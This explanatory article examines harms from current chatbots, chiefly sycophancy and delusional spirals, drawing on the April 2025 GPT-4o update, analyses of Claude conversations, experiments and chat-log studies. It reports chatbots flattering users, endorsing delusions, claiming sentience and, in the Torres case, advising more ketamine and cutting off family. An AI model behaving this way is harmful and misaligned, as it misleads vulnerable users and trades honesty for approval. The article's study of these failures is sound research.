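# Harms from Current Chatbots That Need No General Intelligence: Delusion, Self-Harm, Cognitive Offloading and Disinformation

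## The four harms and how a chatbot works

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on text to predict what comes next. OpenAI, an American company, released the best-known chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. People now use it and its rivals for homework, office work, medical questions and companionship.

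Public argument about the dangers of AI often concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary. Another claim holds that serious harm does not have to wait for AGI, because chatbots already in use cause it. Part of that claim is easy to grant. Few people would call GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that figures in one of the cases below, generally intelligent, so if GPT-4o did serious harm, then serious harm needs no general intelligence. The difficulty lies in the word "cause". People lost touch with reality, took their own lives, let their skills lapse and spread lies long before chatbots existed, and a chatbot that turns up in the history of a harm may have contributed a great deal or nothing. (Whether such harms deserve more attention than the hazards of future systems is a separate dispute.)

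### Delusion, self-harm, cognitive offloading and disinformation

A delusion is a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence. The case report *You're Not Crazy* describes "Ms. A", a medical professional with no history of mania or psychosis who understood language models well from her studies and work. After a long stretch on call without sleep, she began using GPT-4o for everyday tasks and to look for traces of her dead brother. He had worked in software, and three years after his death she wondered whether he had made a digital double of himself that she was "supposed to find". Over another sleepless night, she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information. Such cases usually have other possible causes, and here grief and lack of sleep may explain much of what happened.

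Psychosis is a broader condition than delusion. It is a loss of contact with reality that may include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thought, whereas someone can hold a single delusion and otherwise perceive and reason normally. Not every false belief is a delusion. A user who accepts a wrong date from a chatbot and drops it after seeing an encyclopedia was mistaken, not delusional. The press uses "AI psychosis" loosely for all of these, but mental health experts told The Washington Post, in *Disturbing rise of AI psychosis*, that the phrase is informal and not a clinical diagnosis. "Chatbot-associated psychosis" is more careful because it doesn't imply that the chatbot caused the psychosis.

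Self-harm covers deliberate injury to oneself, including suicide. Suicidal ideation, or thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan, is far more common than suicide. Sewell Setzer died by suicide at 14. His family says that an unhealthy relationship with an AI chatbot spurred him to it, as The Star reported in *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025).

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid to do mental work that a person would otherwise do themselves. Shopping lists and calculators are both used this way, so the practice is not harmful in itself. It becomes harmful when a person later needs a skill they never developed, or when they stop checking the aid. For example, a student might ask a chatbot to solve each algebra exercise, hand in perfect homework, and then be unable to do the exam alone.

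Disinformation is a false claim that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Misinformation is any false claim, whatever the intent. An operator produces disinformation by having an LLM write two hundred comments from invented local residents, all repeating an accusation the operator knows is false. A neighbour who believes one of the comments and passes it on unchanged is spreading only misinformation. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer to an honest question also produces only misinformation, because nobody intended to deceive.

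### How a chatbot produces a reply

An LLM takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). The program picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Language Models* (2023), a tutorial for beginners, illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about when the Second Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence. If the model fills in "1776", the sentence was enough to retrieve a fact from the training text. When a sentence is not enough, the same process still produces a next word, and the result may sound just as good but be false.

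After this first stage, called pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In one common method, people compare alternative replies and mark the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training shifts the LLM towards replies that score highly. If the reward favours length and confidence over accuracy, training pushes the model towards detailed fabrication, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Raters who prefer agreement can also encourage sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

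Before each reply, the chatbot reads its context, which consists of the earlier messages in the conversation and any stored notes. The LLM itself normally stays the same while people talk to it, and only the text it has to continue changes. If a user has written for three hours about a secret mission, those messages and the chatbot's own replies affect which words are likely to come next. A new conversation can include material from an old one only if the chatbot has stored notes. This is useful for remembering a user's nut allergy, but it can also carry a delusion into the new conversation.

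Companies are building products that store more information about their users. In September 2026, OpenAI announced Dots, an always-on assistant that can learn what matters to a user over time. OpenAI describes it as an "extension of you" (Scribner, 2026, *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*).

The conversational form of chatbots also affects how people relate to them. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, a team of mostly physicians, argue that the way companies present and market chatbots encourages people to attribute human qualities to them, and that users often treat them as friends, confidants, partners or therapists. People would probably be less likely to treat a search engine this way if it returned the same sentences as a list of links.

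### Why a fluent reply can be false

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination, a usage unrelated to the psychiatric symptom. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran a test in May 2025. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

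One source of such errors is pretraining, which trains a model to spread probability across the plausible next words. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that this works well in a keyboard, which can suggest both "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna". It can cause errors when the same program has to write the text itself. Many dates are plausible after "Adam Kalai was born on", and the program must choose one, which may be wrong.

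Kalai and colleagues make the point precisely by comparing two tasks. In the first, the model generates statements. In the second, it sorts a mixture, half of it valid statements and half random errors, by treating a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. A model that seldom generates errors must put little probability on them, and would therefore sort well. Turn that round and poor sorting implies poor generation:

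error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − small corrections

The corrections are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match the training text reasonably well. Birthdays illustrate the factor of two. If the training text never gave a person's birthday, a model judging whether a claimed date is true can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time. A model generating the date will be wrong almost every time, because 364 of the 365 possible dates are false. A related result applies to facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

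This statistical pressure does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, and post-training could in principle teach a model to say so when it should. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead because of how most tests are scored. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune for high scores end up with a model that guesses. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and the model would score higher by answering "I don't know".

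The mathematics for pretraining holds under its assumptions. The account of post-training is an argument from incentives, and three of its four proponents work at OpenAI, which sells the models in question. They acknowledge that post-training has reduced hallucinations, including the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Their analysis also covers models that search for information before replying, so search can help but does not, in principle, remove the problem.

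Users can tell little from a chatbot's wording about how reliable its answer is. A person who is unsure of a date tends to hesitate or say "sometime in autumn", but a chatbot can answer "September 30" in the same tone whether the date appeared in its training text a thousand times or never.

### How a rare harm can reach many people

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users on September 29, 2026. Seven months earlier the figure was 900 million, according to CTV News. Both figures may count some people more than once. *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, by Radar Digital, describes OpenAI's published method, which counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie. Someone with two accounts, or someone using a phone and a laptop without logging in, could therefore count twice. Nobody outside the company has a reliable estimate of the overlap.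 But the figures also leave out every rival chatbot.

Chatbots have so many users that even a rare harm could affect thousands of people a year. If, to take an invented rate, chatbot use did grave psychiatric harm to one user in 100,000 each year, that would be 12,000 people a year among 1.2 billion users, and still 6,000 among half as many. Yet a doctor with 2,000 patients, all of them chatbot users, would see one case every fifty years on average. A year-long trial with 1,000 participants using a chatbot would have about a 1% chance of including a single case, and exposing people to such a risk would also raise ethical concerns. Researchers can randomly assign students to study with or without a chatbot, or readers to see one message or another, and measure the difference in an afternoon. For psychosis and suicide, however, they mostly have case reports, court filings and records made for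 other purposes.

Some cases of psychosis that follow chatbot use will also be coincidences. Many people develop psychosis every year for reasons unrelated to software, and once a large share of the population uses chatbots, many of those who fall ill will have used one the week before. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues examined press accounts from April to June 2025 that described 17 cases in detail. They predicted that the number was "only set to rise" as use grew, Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported. That is very likely correct, but reported cases would rise with use even if chatbots contributed nothing. The count therefore cannot show whether chatbots cause psychosis without a base rate, which is how often the illness occurs in a population whatever the suspected cause.

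### Two routes to harm

Delusion, self-harm and the loss of skill through cognitive offloading all affect the chatbot's own user, usually without anybody intending it and often through a use that nobody designed the product for. The American Psychological Association (2025) warned in a health advisory that people frequently use general chatbots for mental health care, which developers did not create them to provide, and that this can harm mental health. In the association's June 2026 survey, 22% of psychologists reported patients who used chatbots for friendship and 13% reported patients who used them for intimate relationships. Such use can evidently help as well. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 41% said that patients used them to reinforce healthy coping skills. These percentages count psychologists, not patients, so they show that psychologists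 encounter such use but not how common it is.

With disinformation, by contrast, someone uses the chatbot against other people. The user gets what they asked for, and the people harmed may never have used a chatbot, so the remedy has to be different. Better replies could protect a user who is losing touch with reality, and a company has some reason to provide them because that user is its customer. A propagandist's chatbot, however, already does what the propagandist wants, and a more capable model may just write better propaganda. The company can refuse the request or close the account, but the propagandist can then try a different model.

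Some cases use both routes. A campaign can publish false articles in the hope that chatbots will find them while searching the web and repeat them to people who ask honest questions. The campaign's operator intends to deceive, but the chatbot's maker and user do not, and the user receives an ordinary wrong answer. Harm to bystanders can also begin on the first route. Arthur C. Evans Jr., chief executive of the psychologists' association, told US regulators in 2025 that chatbots posing as therapists could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others, The Star reported. If a user harmed a bystander in this way, the chatbot would have affected the user first, and better replies might have protected both people.

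## Why chatbots agree with their users

People like to hear that they are right, and companies train chatbots to give replies that people like. This is the usual explanation of sycophancy, and the evidence mostly supports it. People also want true answers, but training can exaggerate the preferences it learns from, so even a mild preference for agreement can produce more than mild sycophancy.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

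Post-training often begins by teaching the LLM to imitate example replies written by people or by existing models. Developers then run the loop of scoring replies and training the model towards the high-scoring ones. The scores can reflect correctness, safety and much else, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Part of the score usually comes from the reward model, which many papers call a preference model.

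Suppose a user writes, "Antibiotics will clear up my cold faster, right?" One reply agrees. Another explains that antibiotics do nothing against the viruses that cause colds. A hundred raters compare the two, and 55 prefer the one that agrees, perhaps because it sounds friendlier or because they believe the same thing about antibiotics. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The reward model must now give each reply a score that fits this split. In the most widely used method, the scores satisfy

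share of raters preferring agreement = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

where the gap is the agreeing reply's score minus the correcting reply's score. A share of 50% would mean a gap of zero, and 55% means a gap of only 0.2.

Next, the company trains the chatbot to score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technical name for the loop.) With only two possible replies, their formula comes down to

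new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(pressure × gap)

Pressure is how hard the training pushes for high scores, as opposed to keeping the model close to where it started. If the model agreed with the antibiotics claim 30% of the time before this step, it would afterwards agree as follows:

| Pressure | Replies that agree |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

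Almost half of the raters preferred the correction, but the user would almost never see it when training pushes hardest for a high score. This kind of training doesn't reproduce the raters' split because it favors whichever reply scores higher, and the agreeing reply scores slightly higher every time.

By the same arithmetic, if 55 raters had preferred the correction, a pressure of 10 would have cut agreement from 30% to about 5%. A model that agreed with the claim only once in 1,000 replies before this training would still agree less than 1% of the time at that pressure, even if raters favoured agreement. We should therefore expect preference training to produce sycophancy mainly where raters lean towards agreement and the model already gave both kinds of reply fairly often.

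Real reward models favour agreement with the user on many questions. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The team then generated more and more replies to each prompt, keeping the one with the top score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

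Chatbots' tendency to agree with their users starts with human raters. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and then measured how well each feature predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also helped. When the team optimised replies against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Preference training is thus a well-supported cause of sycophancy, but it does not increase every form of it.

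### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, since that person is sure to share the misconception. Companies collect such ratings through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in their chatbots, and in April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on them to the training of GPT-4o.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company responded on Sunday by changing the chatbot's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

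OpenAI published two explanations within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* described an update that combined several changes, including the new reward, fresher data and a different use of memory, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

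OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users rather than ordinary users whom the model might flatter. In a trial with a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company relied on the users' reaction and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

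The episode is limited evidence about what makes chatbots agree with their users, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its diagnosis an early assessment, and gave no figures for how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. The trial shows more clearly that users' approval was a poor guide to whether the model was good for them, since they approved of a model that the company withdrew days later for being too agreeable.

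### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Mrinank Sharma, who had led the 2023 study, later looked for similar problems in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, the team had Claude models read and classify the transcripts. The classifiers looked for three kinds of distortion:

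- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that relatives are spying on them.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user hands moral judgments to the chatbot, for example by asking it whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion:** the user lets the chatbot make personal decisions or carry them out, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

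Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three severe categories, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development. The chatbot distorted reality far more often by validating what the user already believed than by inventing things. In most such conversations, the distortion escalated as the user built on each confirmation.

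These figures measure the potential for harm because researchers cannot tell from a transcript of one conversation what the user values or did next. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a potential for harm even if the doctor never misuses it. A user might read "CONFIRMED" on the screen and then have a sister talk them out of the idea. The severe category also covers more than delusion, since it includes fabricated information.

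The researchers looked for signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as a user ending a relationship over a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret something may never return to say so. But they can't tell from a transcript what the user would have believed without the chatbot. The classifier's severity ratings were also only approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but that standard would count "moderate" and "severe" as a match.

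The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words in ways that conflicted with their own values. This is probably because someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, while someone with a new false belief usually doesn't. However, these ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply.

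Approval of this kind does not necessarily carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit distorted replies from a model, generated 32 replies to each, and selected among them with one of Anthropic's standard reward models. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of distorted replies. This reward model did not favor such replies, as users apparently do, but it did not select against them either.

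### What sycophantic advice does to people's judgment

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. In one case reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

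Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. Afterwards, those whose conduct it endorsed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Two experiments with imagined quarrels produced larger effects. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

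This is good evidence that a chatbot's verdict can change how people judge their own behaviour, but weaker evidence that flattery causes the change. The experiments had no neutral chatbot and no group without a chatbot, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues say that participants often read "neutral" replies as approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to build. The outcomes were also intentions stated minutes later, not actions, and nobody knew who had been at fault in the real quarrels.

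Later experiments have filled some of these gaps, with mixed results. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Cheng and Lee, did use a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In a supplementary study with 1,099 people discussing conflicts, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This is not a failed replication, because the measures differ from Cheng's, but it does suggest that the contrast with a disapproving chatbot matters. Findings on self-image also conflict. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues that support its title, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of that kind after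 three weeks of use.

The most direct evidence that a sycophantic chatbot need not polarize its users comes from an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). It gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then some consulted a chatbot while others decided alone. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet people who began on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it, and their accuracy improved on questions with a correct answer. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had expected the opposite. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot.

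Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery, discount it and keep the information. That is plausible for an investment decision, where a chatbot can supply facts the user lacks. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only one side's account and few facts to add. The discounting also seems to fail there. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues repeated the live-chat set-up with 2,610 people, all of whom talked to the sycophantic chatbot. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it somewhat less, but they remained about as sure that they were in the right and about as unwilling to make amends.

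### Whether validation also helps

There is some truth in the objection that people in distress need kindness more than correction, and that a chatbot does them good by making them feel understood. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot well above the neutral one for emotional support, and over three weeks they reported feeling better after talking to it. When 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them.

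The benefit was largely limited to the conversations themselves. After three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt no more understood by other people than users of the neutral one, and their general emotional well-being was no better. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. The difference is small. Because the researchers chose topics on which the user might be acting unwisely, the trial shows little about people who deserve reassurance. Someone who has left a violent partner and wonders whether they overreacted may need to hear that they did not, and saying so would be accurate rather than sycophantic.

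A chatbot can also be warm without endorsing what the user did, at least in a single reply. For example, "That sounds like a miserable week" is kind but doesn't imply that the user was right to shout at a colleague. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied warmth and endorsement independently. They found that endorsement had a large effect on how people judged their own conduct, while a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect. A company could therefore remove much of the endorsement and keep the warmth. This may be harder to do in training, because earlier work cited by Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate and more sycophantic.

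## How a conversation can strengthen a false belief

Experiments on sycophantic advice have mostly measured how a person's judgment changes after one conversation or a few weeks of occasional ones. A delusional spiral is a longer exchange in which the user and chatbot take turns reinforcing a false belief. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

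In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) begin with Torres's case and build a mathematical model of how such a case could happen. Their simulated user is a Bayesian, meaning she revises her confidence exactly as probability theory prescribes. If even she can spiral into delusion, lazy or wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation.

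### The loop as a calculation

The model concerns a single yes-or-no question, written H. In the paper's example, H = 1 means that vaccines are safe, which is the truth, and H = 0 means that they are dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so with a probability of 70%, and otherwise says that they are dangerous.
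2. The chatbot privately draws some relevant facts, written D. The simulations use two per round. If vaccines are safe, each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing to danger. If they are dangerous, the chances are the other way round.
3. The chatbot sends a reply, ρ, that reports one fact. With probability π the reply is sycophantic: the chatbot picks whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, and invents one if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
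4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

Each conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues call a spiral "catastrophic" if the user becomes at least 99% confident in the false answer at any point.

At first the user is undecided, with odds of 1 to 1, and she believes that the chatbot is impartial. A report of danger is then a 3/5 chance if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe, so each one changes her odds as follows:

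new odds of danger = old odds × (3/5 ÷ 2/5) = old odds × 1.5

One such report raises her confidence from 50% to 60%, and five raise it to 88%. Confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Eleven reports bring the odds to about 86 to 1, and twelve bring them to about 130 to 1. Each report of safety divides the odds by 1.5, so to reach 99% she needs twelve more reports of danger than of safety.

An impartial chatbot will almost never give her twelve more reports of danger than of safety. Its reports of safety outnumber its reports of danger by three to two in the long run, so the chance of this ever happening is (2/3)^12, which is less than 1%. Sycophancy makes it far more likely by tying the evidence to her opinion. Once she is 60% confident of danger, she voices that view in 60% of rounds, which brings more reports of danger, which lead her to voice it more often. The same loop strengthens a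 belief in safety equally well, so many simulated users become very sure of the truth. When every reply is sycophantic (π = 1), the replies contain no information about vaccines, and half of the users spiral into the false answer.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of π. Even at π = 0.1, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled some users, but fewer at every level, because nothing in the user's next message reinforced its errors.

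### Why truthfulness and warnings do not remove the effect

To stop the chatbot from inventing things, a company might make it search for sources and cite them, while still training it to please. In the model, such a chatbot can only choose which of the two true facts to report.

That choice is enough to mislead a user. Both facts point to safety in 3/5 × 3/5 = 36% of rounds. In the other 64%, the chatbot can give a user who has just voiced a fear of danger a true report that supports it, whereas an impartial chatbot would do so only 40% of the time. If she keeps voicing the fear to a fully sycophantic chatbot, she will hear more true evidence for it than against it, and she takes that evidence for a fair sample. In the simulations, the truthful sycophant caused fewer spirals than the one that invents facts, but the rate still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial chatbot's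 rate from π = 0.1.

Another remedy is to warn the user. The informed user in the model knows that the chatbot may flatter her but not how often, so after each reply she revises her estimates of both H and π. If the chatbot agrees with nearly everything, she soon notices and stops learning from it. Spirals are much rarer for her at every level of π, but they still occur, because a chatbot that flatters only some of the time provides information she would be wrong to ignore, and she can't tell which of its agreeable replies were flattery. Her risk stayed significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, then fell at higher π as the flattery became obvious.

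Combining the two remedies doesn't remove the effect either. The truthful sycophant did more damage to an informed user than the one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect, and the arithmetic supports this. In 36% of the rounds in which the user voices the fear, the truthful chatbot has only reassuring facts to report, so it looks more impartial than it is.

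However, the effects on informed users are necessarily small. If such a user starts undecided and the chatbot behaves in one of the ways she allows for, her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the false answer is at most about 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of π she considers possible. This is because a well-informed Bayesian who is 99% sure is seldom wrong. The uninformed user lacks this protection because she reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot. The paper's title is therefore accurate, but the large effects all come from users who misjudge the chatbot.

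This would make warnings quite valuable if people responded to them as the simulated user does, but they may not. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but kept spiralling. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tried a warning banner, which also did little to change people's judgments.

### What the calculation leaves out

The simulated user has no other source of information, such as a sister, doctor or encyclopedia, and the simulation leaves out poor sleep and loneliness. Her belief is also too easy to change to count as a delusion, since twelve extra reports of safety would bring her from 99% confidence back to even odds. The model therefore explains how someone could become very sure of something false, but not why they would stay sure when a friend showed them the evidence.

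*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) begins to fill some of the gaps by adding the user's own biases and "love for flattery" to the mathematics. In the resulting model, a person can switch between two stable states of opinion, one of them delusional. Emotional attachment is another gap. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional bonds, treats attachment as distinct from sycophancy. A chatbot can agree with a false mathematical claim without encouraging any attachment, or try to form a bond without agreeing to anything false.

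Chandra and colleagues chose their numbers to be plausible rather than fitting them to data on real users, so the simulated rates are not forecasts either. They cite a rough estimate that leading LLMs are sycophantic 50–70% of the time. If real users were like the uninformed simulated user, a substantial share of long conversations would end in catastrophe at that level of sycophancy. But Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that severe potential for distorted beliefs was rare in the Claude conversations they analysed. Most people evidently have some protection that the simulated user lacks, perhaps other sources of information, less interest in the question or more stubbornness.

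### What the chat logs of 19 users contain

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs from 19 people. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the team surveyed people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically and asked them to upload their logs. More logs came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for such users, and journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories. Every log in the sample contains delusional thinking because the team excluded those that showed no sign of it, so the sample can't show how common delusional spirals are.

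The stories vary. One user came to believe that they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. The chatbot made the first mistake in this case by giving an erroneous explanation of physics, from which the user's idea grew, whereas in the Bayesian model the user always speaks first and the chatbot follows. Another user began by writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character the chatbot was playing. A third asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another.

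The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The shortest log has 125 messages, and the three longest make up more than half of the total. Where the researchers could identify the LLM, it was usually GPT-4o.

There was too much text to read closely, so the team read samples and listed 53 behaviours to look for, which they narrowed to 28. These "codes" cover sycophancy, delusional content, the relationship between user and chatbot, the user's mental health, and talk of harm. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google LLM, then read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 counted as a match, though some codes required at least 9.

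To check the machine's labels, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, 560 in all. Three team members judged each message without seeing the machine's verdict. The machine matched the majority of them 78% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement (Cohen's kappa), that comes to 0.57, and the people agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.61 on a similar scale. The machine's errors ran mostly in one direction. It flagged 299 messages, of which people confirmed 183, and it missed only eight that they thought it should have flagged. The published rates are therefore probably too high, and some are much shakier than others:

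| Behaviour | Share of that speaker's messages | Flags that people confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

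The shares are averages across the 19 participants, so the longest logs don't dominate. The figure for claims of sentience looks fairly reliable. The figure for grand significance may be much too high, although the logs contain many real examples, such as a chatbot comparing a user to Einstein.

Moore and colleagues also report totals for groups of codes. At least one kind of sycophancy appears in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages (above 80% according to the paper's introduction), and delusional content appears in more than 45% of all messages. Both groups are broad, since sycophancy includes summarising what the user has just said, as counsellors do, and delusional content includes mystical talk of "awakening" or "resonance". The study also has no comparison group. GPT-4o might have praised 65% of the messages of people planning a kitchen too, in which case praise alone would not explain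 why these 19 people fell into delusional spirals.

### Romance and long conversations

All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it in at least five messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. On average, conversations continued for more than twice as many messages after a romantic message from either side as after other messages at the same relative point.

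Romance may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also both talk for longer and become romantic, and a long conversation gives romance more time to develop. The statistical method can't separate these possibilities. It compares messages at the same fraction of the way through, and the halfway point leaves 500 messages in a 1,000-message conversation but only ten in a 20-message one. Anything that turns up mostly in long conversations will therefore seem to predict a long remainder, even if it appeared only because the conversation was already long. The regression also has no term for differences between individuals, so a few talkative, romantic users could produce much of the pattern.

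To learn more about cause, researchers need to look at the order of events. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using logs from 19 users recruited through the same support group and media contacts. In their model, each delusional message makes further delusional messages more likely from both speakers, and this effect fades as the conversation goes on. A version in which the user and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs far better than one in which the chatbot has no influence on the user.

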